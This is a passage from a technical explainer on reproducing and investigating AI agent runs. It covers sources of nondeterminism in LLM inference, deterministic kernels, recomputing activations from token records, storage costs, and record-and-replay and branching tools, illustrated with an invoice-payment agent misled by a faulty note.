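Yuan and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025). They gave maths and programming problems to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model ran with greedy decoding in 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

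The largest effect was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of thought. On AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The abstract reports these figures as a variation of "up to 9%" and a difference of 9,000 tokens, which readers could easily mistake for the gap between the best and worst setups, though that gap must be larger.

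AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is less than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was about 1 point. But over 90% of its MATH500 answers differed somewhere between setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Models that don't write long chains of thought varied less. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME'24, the standard deviation was 1.7 points for accuracy and 211 tokens for output length. Part of the difference in length variation comes from the experiment's token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

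The type of GPU seems to affect the output more than the batch does. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares three types of GPU. With greedy decoding, at least two of them produced different texts for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the task. On a single type of GPU, changes in the batch alone altered 6% to 25% of texts.

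A model's text often changes while its final answer stays the same. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, while Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 and its final answer on 16. Accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point for each model. A company that only wants to know how good a model is can mostly ignore this variation, but someone trying to explain one particular answer can't, because that answer may be one of the few that changed.

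### One different token in a long agent run

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, generating 512 tokens for each, and then ran the same requests in changing batches. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

These were single replies, but in an agent run, a difference in one reply can also change what the model reads in later calls. Suppose the invoice agent has read the faulty note and is deciding what to do. If it goes straight to the payment, it may be so likely to pay 1041 that rounding won't change that step. But a few tokens earlier, "I'll follow the note" and "I'll check the supplier's email" may have been almost equally likely. If rounding leads the agent to check the email, it finds the right number and pays 1047. It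 may also correct the note, which changes how it handles Harlow's next bill.

In Xin and colleagues' test, 33 of 1,319 answers (2.5%) changed. As a rough calculation, if each of 100 model calls had an independent 2.5% chance of leading to a different action, about 92% of reruns would contain at least one different action. The true figure for a real agent could be much higher or lower, because the test used school maths problems rather than agent decisions, and an agent's calls aren't independent. An agent that takes a different route may also still finish the job in the same way. If the agent runs at a temperature above 0 and nobody saved the seed, sampling will probably cause more variation than rounding.

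One failed rerun is therefore weak evidence. If the agent pays 1047 when an investigator re-executes Friday's session, the record may be missing an input, or the server may have had a different load. Several reruns help to distinguish these explanations. If the agent pays 1041 in 60 of 100 reruns, Friday's payment needs no special explanation. If it never pays 1041, the investigator should look for something missing from the record.

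### Fixing the order of addition

Computing with more digits reduces the problem because rounding can flip fewer near-ties, though it can still flip some. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but converts each one to 32 bits before using it. It needs 34% less memory than running everything in FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged in their test. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports lower divergence rates for LayerCast, at most 0.51% but not always zero.

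Batch-invariant kernels can remove the variation completely if everything else in the setup stays the same. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one kernel with the same settings for every batch size, even when another would be faster. Attention is harder because a long context can leave most of the GPU idle unless the kernel splits the work. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 keys into four pieces of 250 in one batch and into a different number of pieces in another. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so 1,000 keys always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

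Xin and colleagues point out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that much of the variation comes from switching between them. Their system, Detent, analyses the code that selects the kernels and finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice (six for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B). Detent sets these to constants that suit the expected traffic. If the traffic changes, the constants may no longer suit it, which made generation about four times slower in one test. Changing the constants can also change the text, so anyone who wants to reproduce an output later has to record them.

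Batch invariance isn't enough if the number of GPUs changes. When several GPUs share a matrix multiplication, each one adds up its own part of a sum and then they combine the results. With eight numbers, two GPUs add four each, while four GPUs add two each, so the grouping is different. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, use a fixed tree instead:

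((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

One GPU can compute the whole tree of additions, two can compute half each, and four can compute one pair each, but the additions are the same in every case. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on AIME'24 with fixed random seeds in 12 setups, which combined four GPU counts with three batch sizes. Ordinary BF16 gave 12 different texts per problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87, and also using the trees reduced it to 1. These comparisons were between machines with the same type of GPU.

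### Checking the tokens or padding the batch

Two other systems keep most of the ordinary fast kernels and control the size of the batches they process. Both do this because most kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change.

LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, generates tokens in the normal way and checks them every few dozen tokens. To check them, it runs the model over them again in a group of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token doesn't match, the system replaces it with the token from the check, discards everything after it and continues from there. It also overwrites the KV cache with the values from the check, because small errors in the cache could affect later tokens. The user receives only tokens that have passed. The method is reasonably fast because a model can process many tokens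 in parallel but has to generate them one by one. The operator can turn it on for only some requests.

CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, avoids the need for checks. It reads each new prompt separately, so that other prompts can't affect the calculation. When it generates tokens, it fills every batch up to the same size, such as 256, with dummy entries. This is efficient when most of the places hold real requests and wasteful when they don't. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once it padded the batch beyond 64. (vLLM is another open-source engine.)

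Zhao and colleagues prove that their method gives the same output in any batch if the kernels behave as they assume. Their test of the working system compared 32 prompts on each of three models and found no differences. The test is less convincing than the proof because each reply had at most eight tokens, and the Feynman texts didn't diverge until token 103.

### What determinism costs

Published slowdowns range from a few per cent to a factor of ten, partly because researchers measure different things. If a job takes 50% longer, its throughput (the number of tokens the server produces per second) falls by only a third. Latency, the time a user waits, can grow by a much larger percentage if the server falls behind and requests start to queue.

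Thinking Machines Lab ran 1,000 requests through Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Default vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42. LMSYS cites the increase from 26 to 42 seconds as a "61.5% slowdown", which is equivalent to a 38% drop in throughput.

| Source | Deterministic method | Model and hardware | Cost relative to the ordinary mode |
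|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 62% longer running time |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode | Qwen3-8B, H200 | 34% longer running time on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 PCIe | 24–36% lower throughput |
| Zhang and colleagues | Batch-invariant kernels and fixed trees | Qwen3-8B, four H20s | 22–63% higher latency |
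| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Three large models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B | Up to 74% lower throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | 4–17% higher latency per token |

LMSYS's 34% increase in running time is equivalent to a 26% loss of throughput, which is within the range Gond and colleagues reported for the same engine. Zhao and colleagues' 74% loss is much larger and means a job takes nearly four times as long. They tested a different engine and far larger models, and the slower matrix multiplication accounted for most of the extra time.

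Xin and colleagues report even larger slowdowns for the engines' own deterministic modes. Depending on the load, these modes took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as ordinary mode in SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM. The largest slowdowns came from servers whose queues kept growing. When each system ran at a load it could handle, the gap was much smaller, though in the two cases they report the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent.

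How much repeatability slows a server also depends on how many requests need it. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server handled 11 requests, and only one needed a deterministic reply. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed down all 11, and throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415, compared with 911 under LLM-42.

Studies disagree more about LLM-42's speed when every request has to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on nearly all of their workloads. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels, and Xin and colleagues measured its latency at roughly four to five times Detent's. Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Xin and colleagues report that SGLang's deterministic mode runs 1.76 times as fast in the version they used as in the older one on which Gond and colleagues built LLM-42. The model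 matters too. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 threw away 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B but 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so a small error can change which ones it uses.

### What engines and commercial services offer

Both major open-source engines now have a deterministic mode, but operators have to switch it on. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta feature that works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel ones, and lists the models the developers have tested it on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists only three attention backends (alternative sets of attention kernels) that support the mode.

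*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both modes in recent versions of the engines. It checked whether the model's scores for the next token were identical down to the last bit, which is a stricter test than comparing the text. With Llama3.1-8B and the FlashAttention 3 backend, every comparison matched in both engines. With Gemma3-4B, neither engine matched in every comparison. In vLLM with the same backend, 193 of 296 comparisons matched when the batch changed, and none of 90 matched when the server processed the prompt in pieces of a different size. This doesn't contradict vLLM's documentation, because its list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3. However, an investigator can't assume the setting works for every model.

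Qin and colleagues compared generating a reply token by token with reading the finished text in one pass, as an investigator would when recomputing activations from a log. With SGLang's Triton backend, only 3 of 384 comparisons matched on Llama3.1-8B, although every comparison between batches did. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also gave computer-checked proofs that Vosti's scheduling and memory management can't change the scores as long as the kernels meet certain conditions, and they verified the kernels with a separate program.

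Customers of a commercial API have much less control, because the provider chooses the hardware, the kernels and the batches. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, but a seed fixes only the random draws. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Atıl and colleagues (2025) in which every hosted model tested gave varying outputs under settings that should have been deterministic. On some tasks, the gap between the best and worst results possible across repeated runs was as large as 70%. Providers could choose to offer deterministic replies, and DeepSeek already uses batch-invariant kernels in the system that trains its V4 models.

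A deterministic mode is most useful if it was on when the incident happened. An investigator with the same engine version, settings, and type and number of GPUs can then check the recorded output exactly. Switching the mode on afterwards makes the reruns agree with each other, but not necessarily with the original. If Friday's session ran in the ordinary mode, the investigator could get 100 identical reruns in which the agent pays 1047.

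## Storing activations or computing them again

A full token record shows which tokens a model picked, even if rounding affected the choice, but it doesn't contain the activations. Whoever runs the agent could save the activations as it works, but this takes an enormous amount of storage. If the model is a transformer with fixed weights, someone can usually compute them again later.

### Running the model on its own transcript

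A transformer's activations at any position depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that position, because the model never compares a token's query with the keys of later tokens. An investigator can therefore run the whole recorded text through the model in one pass and get the activations at every position, including those where the model originally chose its next token. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model still computes a probability for every possible next token, but the software always continues with the recorded one.

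Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used this method to study how models decide whether to call a tool. They generated reasoning and answers with vLLM and saved the text. Then they ran the models over each prompt and its recorded output, copied the activations at chosen positions and trained probes on them. They didn't have to save any activations during generation.

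The investigator doesn't need the random seed either, because the token record already contains the results of the random draws. Someone generating Friday's text again from scratch would need the seed to reproduce those draws.

Teacher forcing also keeps rounding errors from growing. The model reads the recorded text at every step, so small errors in the earlier keys and values can't change the words it reads.

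A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer computes its keys and values from this list with fixed weights, so the KV cache holds no information of its own. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* by rebuilding the keys and values of six small models from the residual stream. In ordinary attention layers, the results matched the cache bit for bit. In Gemma 3-4B, the residual stream takes 5 KB per token, while the cached keys and values take 136 KB. The list that enters the first layer is the token's entry in a lookup table, so the token's number is enough to start the calculation.

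The shortcut failed in 29 of Gemma's 34 layers, where each token can attend only to a window of recent ones. The rebuilt keys had the wrong positions, and the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance. When Qasim and colleagues ran the full text through Gemma at every step with no cache, it produced the same 30 tokens as with the cache. The shortcut therefore probably failed because it handled the information wrongly, not because any was missing.

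Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had three models solve maths problems in FP16, another 16-bit format, with and without the cache, and all 31,500 pairs of texts differed. In FP32, none of the texts they compared differed. This is good evidence that cached and cache-free runs can round differently, but it doesn't test teacher forcing, because each run continued from its own tokens. The size of the effect is also hard to attribute to rounding alone, and something else in the set-up may have differed. In one model, the activations of the two runs were almost unrelated after a single layer, although Chodavarapu and Xu put the typical rounding error in a sum at 0.036%.

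### What the record has to contain

Running a model on an incomplete record doesn't cause an error. If an investigator gives the model Friday's request and payment without the note, it computes a complete set of activations for a session that never took place. The same happens if the record lacks the system prompt or the chain of thought.

Saved probabilities can help catch this. An engine can store the probability the model gave each output token, and teacher forcing recomputes them. If the stored probability for "1041" is 95% and the recomputed one is 30%, the investigator should suspect missing text or the wrong weights before rounding.

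The record should contain the token numbers as well as the text. According to *Miles v0.1* (RadixArk, 2026), a conversation rebuilt from its messages may split into different tokens, lose earlier reasoning, or contain a tool call with its arguments written in another form. RadixArk's software for training agents saves the token numbers after every model call and reuses them on the next call, even if the harness sends back a slightly different version of the history. In its loosest setting, however, the software compares only the role and visible text of each message, so it can treat two messages with different tool calls as the same and keep a call the agent never made.

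Some harnesses also shorten or split the model's context during a task. A model call that follows such a change has different activations from one that reads the full history, so an investigator needs the exact context of each call, not just a single transcript of the whole day.

The investigator needs the original weights too. If a company replaces a model under the same name, or retires it and deletes the weights, nobody can recompute the activations from the tokens. During training, the weights can change partway through a task. *Miles v0.1* describes groups of runs whose tokens come from several versions of the weights, so the record must include the version that produced each token.

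Teacher forcing doesn't work as well for models that do some of their reasoning without writing tokens. Some experimental designs feed the last layer's activations back in as the next input. If these steps are deterministic, an investigator can run them again from the last written token. But there are no recorded tokens to force during these steps, so rounding errors carry over from one step to the next. If the steps include random draws, the investigator needs the seed or the saved activations.

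### Recomputing every bit

Activations that are correct up to rounding are good enough for many purposes. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) investigated whether a rerun could match the original exactly without a deterministic mode. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another software library for running models, on prompts that were typically 10,000 tokens long. To compare generation under different conditions, Cankaya used teacher forcing, which made every run process the same tokens.

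The repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same batch, type of GPU, software versions, number format, kernels and division of each layer between GPUs. Depending on the software, the comparison covered the next-token probabilities, the attention keys, and sometimes the activations between layers. Two A100 cards from different hosting companies, with different connections to the rest of the computer, also gave identical results, but an A100 and an H100, which are from different generations of NVIDIA GPU, gave different ones.

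Batch size is the only condition on this list that normally changes while the model is running. Adding other requests to the batch usually changed the first request's results, but the text of those other requests never did. An investigator can therefore substitute dummy text for the other requests, at least under the conditions Cankaya tested. The host only has to log one extra integer per forward pass, the number of requests in the batch. At four bytes per integer, that adds 6 KB for a 1,500-token reply.

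Batch size stopped affecting the results when the model read a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens at once. When the model generated tokens one at a time, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, but this became rarer as the text grew longer.

Cankaya found one real source of randomness. Some models store their weights as small integers to save memory, and a kernel has to convert them back before use. One such kernel used atomic additions, which happen in whatever order the parallel processors finish, and that order can't be reproduced from a record of the settings. Qwen3-8B gave different results on repeated runs with this kernel but identical results with another kernel for the same weights. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results also varied, which Cankaya traced to its integer conversion as well.

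For models without atomic additions, Cankaya lists what the host has to record:

- the exact GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format the server used
- how the server divided the model between GPUs, both when reading the prompt and when generating
- the versions of all the software, and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each forward pass

If a server reads some requests' prompts in the same pass as it generates tokens for others, the host also has to record which requests were at which stage and how long each request was. The list leaves out the temperature and the seed because they affect the choice of tokens, not the calculation that leads up to it. Batch-invariant kernels remove the need to log the batch size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a set of these kernels in which two handle different loads but add their numbers in the same order, with little loss of speed.

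*ScaleRLT* (2026), a study of transformers that pass each token through the same layers several times, found that an exact match requires repeating the whole schedule. All 167 of the main tests matched exactly when the original batches, order of steps and kernels were repeated. Switching to another set of kernels never gave an exact match, even though both sets chose the same tokens in every comparison. In a 16-bit format, the logarithm of a token's probability differed by up to 1.2, which means that one calculation gave the token more than three times the probability that the other did. An investigator therefore can't assume that the activations are nearly the same just because the tokens match.

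### Models that choose between experts

Rounding matters more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. A small router in each layer picks the experts, and a rounding error can change its choice when two experts have nearly equal scores.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-30B-A3B to generate answers to 2,048 maths problems in SGLang, then ran the same tokens through Megatron, a program for training models. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Cankaya got identical probabilities when running the same model repeatedly in vLLM, so the disagreement came from changing the software and isn't inherent to the model.

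Ma and colleagues solved much of the problem by saving the routers' choices and reusing them in the second run. The mismatch between the two programs' probabilities, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they found for a model without experts. This slowed training by 3.45%. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes combining the same method with 32-bit arithmetic for some operations, which reduced the divergence to about 0.00013.

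*Miles v0.1* puts the record of expert choices at about 60 MB for a run of 32,000 tokens through 60 layers, with eight experts per layer and four bytes per choice. The record is far larger than the tokens but far smaller than the activations. It may not be enough for models that store their numbers in 4 bits. *miniTE* (2026) reports that these models' outputs in two engines still differed by 4% to 76%, depending on the layer and the operation, even when the experts matched.

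### Reproducing a GPU's results on an ordinary processor

An investigator may not have the type of GPU that the host used, so Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) and reproduces each of the GPU's rounding steps.

The emulator has to copy the hardware's behaviour in detail. For example, one unit of an A100 adds eight products to a running total in a single step. It lines the numbers up with the largest one, cuts off any digits that fall outside a fixed width and adds them. GPUs also use built-in approximations for functions such as exponentials. Cankaya ran these functions on real GPUs and saved the results in tables, one of which covers every 32-bit input. A separate catalogue lists which kernel NVIDIA's software picks for each matrix size.

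Most of the validation tested separate parts of Qwen3-4B, a small model in which every token uses all the weights. In the layers' feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own, the emulator's results exactly matched those of four types of GPU (A100, H100, L40 and L40S). The emulator also matched all 71 million numbers that Cankaya checked in an attention block for a 4,000-token sequence. A pass through all 36 layers matched too, though the published results show this only for the A100.

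The emulator failed to match the GPU in one case. On an H100 with a 100-token text, 37.9% of the numbers in one multiplication differed because NVIDIA's library had switched to a family of kernels whose design isn't public. Cankaya hasn't tested the emulator on other companies' chips or on mixture-of-experts models, though an inspection of one such model's router code found no operation that the emulator lacks. Xin and colleagues mention another system, Hawkeye, that replays a GPU's matrix multiplications on a CPU.

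The amount of arithmetic is manageable. A forward pass takes roughly

2 × (active parameters) × (tokens)

operations, where the active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token. A model with 100 billion of them needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations to process 6,000 tokens. At the speed Cankaya assumes for a large server CPU, that takes about 75 seconds. Cankaya expects emulation to multiply the work by at least ten, so the total would be 12 minutes or more. The formula leaves out part of the attention calculation and increasingly underestimates the work for long texts.

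The host can save a hash (a short code computed from a set of numbers) of the last layer's activations at the final token, so that an investigator can easily check a recomputation. If the recomputed hash matches, the investigator can be confident that the rest of the calculation matches too. But the investigator can't use the hash to tell how close a failed attempt came, because even the smallest rounding difference changes it completely.

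### What full storage would take

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, work out the cost of saving activations from a model the size of Llama-3.1-70B. It has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers per token, and each number takes two bytes. A run of 1,500 tokens therefore gives

1,500 × 8,192 × 80 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.97 GB

for one type of activation, such as the layers' outputs. Saving the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts as well brings the total to about 5.9 GB. The token record for the same run takes 6 KB at four bytes per token, so one type of activation takes up about 330,000 times as much space.

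Desai and colleagues' system generated about 20 tokens per second with this model on four GPUs while capturing activations. An agent writing at that speed for 24 hours would produce 1.73 million tokens. Storing one type of activation for those tokens would take 2.3 TB, and storing all three would take 6.8 TB, compared with 7 MB for the tokens themselves. These figures exclude the tokens the agent reads, which often far outnumber those it writes.

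The model's weights take about 140 GB in a 16-bit format. At 20 tokens per second, the outputs of its layers would fill the same space in about an hour and a half. Keeping an old model therefore takes much less storage than saving all its activations, particularly since one copy of the weights works for every run.

Researchers who save activations usually keep only a small part of them. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, recorded 11 models as they solved 1,500 problems, at least five times each. They kept only five layers and every tenth token, and still had about 3 TB of data, most of it activations. Keeping every layer and every token would have produced 56 to 128 times as much activation data, depending on the model.

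They also report that saving activations slowed generation "substantially", without giving a figure, and that the local runs took weeks to months. Desai and colleagues say that their capture method doesn't slow the model down, but they compare its speed with an older tool that reruns the model for every layer, and don't report how fast their own system runs with capture switched off. The slowdown probably depends a lot on how quickly the software can move the data off the GPU.

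### Full storage, selective storage or recomputation

Selective storage can take very little space if the operator knows in advance what will matter. With the 70-billion-parameter model, saving the output of every layer at a single token before each of 1,000 actions would take 1.3 GB. An investigator who later wanted to know how the model processed a note several thousand tokens earlier would have no stored activations for that note, but could recompute them from the tokens.

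The table compares the options for the same model and a day-long run.

| Option | Cost | Fidelity | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storage | 2.3 TB for each type of activation, and slower generation | Exact | Whoever runs the model, during the run |
| Selective storage | About 1 GB in the example above | Exact for the saved part only | Whoever runs the model, during the run |
| Ordinary recomputation | 7 MB of tokens, a copy of the weights, and one more pass through the model | Correct up to rounding, with larger errors possible in mixture-of-experts models | Anyone with the weights and the full token record, at any later time |
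| Exact recomputation | The same, plus a few megabytes of batch sizes, and matching GPUs or an emulator | Identical in every bit if the kernels use no atomic additions | Someone who also has the host's technical records |

Ordinary recomputation of activations can be faster than the original run because the model processes many recorded tokens at once. Exact recomputation on GPUs may have to follow the original schedule and process the reply one token at a time, because processing it in one pass changes the rounding.

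A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can use any of the four, but a customer of a commercial API normally can't use any, because the provider keeps the weights and often hides the chain of thought. If the invoice agent uses such an API, the company can give an investigator the clerk's request, the note and the payment, but only the provider can compute what happened inside the model as it read the note.

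## Replay tools for agents: what they reproduce and what they leave out

A company that uses a hosted model can record every reply the model sends, but it can't compute what happened inside the model. Replay tools feed the recorded replies back to the agent's program, a method that comes from debugging ordinary software.

### Recording an ordinary program

Some bugs appear once and then not again for weeks because they depend on details such as the exact moment a signal arrived. Developers at Mozilla built rr to record such runs and replay them. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that rr relies on processors being mostly deterministic. A program that starts from the same memory and receives the same inputs will do the same thing again. So rr draws a boundary around the program and saves everything that crosses it, plus anything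 inside it that could vary by chance.

rr records what passes between a program and the operating system. When the program requests something from the system, such as the contents of a file, rr saves the result. It also saves the exact point at which each interruption arrived, and it runs only one thread at a time to prevent races between threads. During replay, rr runs the program up to each request, then writes the saved result into memory instead of carrying out the request. The program then executes the same instructions on the same data, and a developer can stop anywhere and inspect any variable. On programs that do little in parallel, including Firefox's tests, recording and replay took less than twice the normal running time.

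### The same method for agents

agentrr, a tool still in alpha release, applies this method to AI agents. Its project page, *Deterministic record-and-replay debugger for AI agent runs*, lists what it records: every model call, tool call, clock reading and random draw. For Friday's invoice session, a complete recording of this kind might contain:

1. the time, which the harness read at the start of the session
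2. the saved note, which it loaded from the notes store
3. its request to the model, and the model's reply asking to pay 1041
4. a random number, which it used as the payment reference
5. its call to the payment service, and the confirmation

During replay, each request the harness makes, such as for the time or the note, returns Friday's result. The harness repeats the same steps without transferring any money.

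If the recorder misses one of these, the harness gets a live value during replay instead. For example, if the harness puts the date in its request to the model and the clock wasn't recorded, the replayed request contains the date of the replay and differs from the original. According to *The Log is the Agent*, code that reads the clock directly passes permissive replay in the paper's system but fails strict replay, which identifies the event responsible.

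### What a fidelity score measures

agrepl, which Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, describes, records at the network. It places a proxy between the agent and the outside world, which intercepts all the agent's web traffic and saves each request and response. The developer doesn't have to change the agent's code. To replay a run, agrepl starts the original command again, computes a key from each request, finds the saved exchange with that key and returns the saved response. Nothing goes out to the network. Mudasiru ran 250 replays over five workloads and reports a fidelity of 1.0 and a 98.3% reduction in the median time per step.

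A perfect replay score is good evidence that the lookup works, but little evidence about the agent's decisions, because the responses are copies and can't differ from the originals. The agrepl documentation states, "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution." Replay can fail if the program sends a request with no match in the recording, so a perfect score mainly shows that this didn't happen. Replay is also fast because reading a saved reply takes much less time than running a model.

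A network recorder also misses anything that doesn't use the network. Many tools are functions inside the agent's program that do things like total a spreadsheet column or query a local database. These run again on every replay, so one that writes to a file will write to it again. Local memory has the same problem. If the invoice agent keeps its notes in a file on its own disk, the replayed harness will load whatever the file contains today. If someone has corrected the note since Friday, the investigator's only copy of the old version is in the recorded request to the model.

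*NovaFabric* describes a recorder that served every model reply from the recording in all ten test scenarios but didn't substitute the recorded tool responses. As a result, only two of the ten workloads ran to completion.

Fidelity also depends on what the tester compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without calling a model. When they set the random seed once at the start of each run, 42 runs (59%) matched the originals in every printed output, every database change and the test result. Most of the others failed because login tokens in the printed text had different expiry times. When they compared only the databases and test results, 66 runs (93%) matched. Resetting the seed before every interaction raised these counts to 68 and 70.

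### The model's choice comes from the recording

When rr replays Firefox, the processor reruns the code that makes each decision, and the developer can inspect the values that went into it. Agent replay supplies the model's reply from the recording, just as it supplies the time, instead of running the model again. It therefore reproduces the program around the model but doesn't test why the model made its choice.

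Replay is still useful for finding which part of the agent went wrong. If the recorded reply specifies 1047 and the program paid 1041, the fault is in the harness, and a developer can replay the session and follow the number through the code line by line. Replay is also an easy way to check that a fix to the harness works. But if the reply specifies 1041, the harness carried out the model's choice correctly, and replay can't explain that choice. Deterministic serving or recomputed activations can include the model in the replay, but they too only repeat the original choice. To learn what the choice depended on, someone has to change something and let the model choose again.

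### Branching from a recorded run

In branching replay, the software replays recorded results up to a chosen point, changes one thing there, and lets the agent continue live. *Causal Agent Replay* supports five kinds of change: sampling the model's action again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the context, and switching to another model.

Suppose an investigator restores Friday's session to the point just before the model reads the note, changes the number in the note to 1047, and lets the agent run. The agent pays 1047. This result doesn't prove that the faulty note caused the mistake, because the agent might have had a 20% chance of paying 1047 even with the note unchanged.

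The remedy is to run both versions from the same point several times, with a simulated payment service that lists both invoices as open at the start of each run. The numbers might come out like this:

| | 5 runs per branch | 20 runs per branch |
|---|---|---|
| Paid 1047 with the faulty note | 1 | 4 |
| Paid 1047 with the corrected note | 4 | 16 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if the note makes no difference | 21% | 0.04% |

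The last row comes from Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts. The gap is 60 percentage points in both columns, but with five runs per branch it could easily be due to chance.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark around this comparison. Small models act as agents in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. A second model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action for it. The software restores the run to that step by executing all the earlier actions again and checking that every tool result is identical to the original. The agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from its own original action, which Canale and Soulis call the placebo. The score is

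(successes after the new action − successes after the original action) / 5

The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on average, although its lead over the others wasn't statistically reliable.

The selection of test cases shows how much an agent's success can depend on luck. Canale and Soulis started with 78 failures that looked systematic, because the agent had also failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task. They restarted each one five times from an early point without changing anything. In 16 cases the agent succeeded at least twice, so they dropped those. Researchers can exclude unstable cases, but an accident investigator has to work with the run that went wrong, even if it is unstable.

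A change can also fix a failed run without correcting the original cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Forcing the invoice agent to look up the supplier's email before it pays would probably fix Friday's payment, but the faulty note would still be just as much a cause of the original error.

### Later steps also change

The placebo also solves a problem with letting an agent continue live. The agent makes all its later decisions again, so a change to an unimportant early step can seem to have a large effect.

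*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces 0 or 1. The first and third steps affect nothing. The second represents looking something up and is a coin flip. The fourth represents acting on what was found and copies the second with 90% reliability. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth steps.

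If both of those steps gave 1 in a recorded run, the outcome was 1. Redrawing the first step and rerunning the rest of the chain also repeats the second step's coin flip, so the average outcome falls to 0.5. Redrawing the second step also gives 0.5. Compared with the recorded run, the irrelevant first step and the decisive second step therefore have the same effect, and more runs won't distinguish them. A placebo branch keeps the step's original value but also reruns everything after it. Compared with that branch, the first step's effect is zero and the second's is 0.45.

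*Causal Agent Replay* deals with this differently, by looking for the last step at which redrawing the action still makes a clear difference. It treats that step as the point where the agent committed itself. Mahale reuses the recorded run's random draws in the later steps, so those steps change only if the intervention changes them. Irrelevant steps then have no effect. In 60 runs of the chain, the two methods picked different steps 52 times. *Causal Agent Replay*'s rule always chose the fourth step, where the outcome became fixed, while Mahale's usually chose the second, which supplied the information. Both are reasonable answers to "which step caused it?", so an investigator should say which one they mean.

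Reusing the random draws can also hide a step's effect. In about one run in ten, the fourth step makes its copying error and gives the opposite of the second. Replaying such a run with the same draws repeats the error, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the second step does, and this decisive step appears to have no effect. A measured effect of zero in one recorded run doesn't show that a step was unimportant.

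### Repairing a failure or getting lucky

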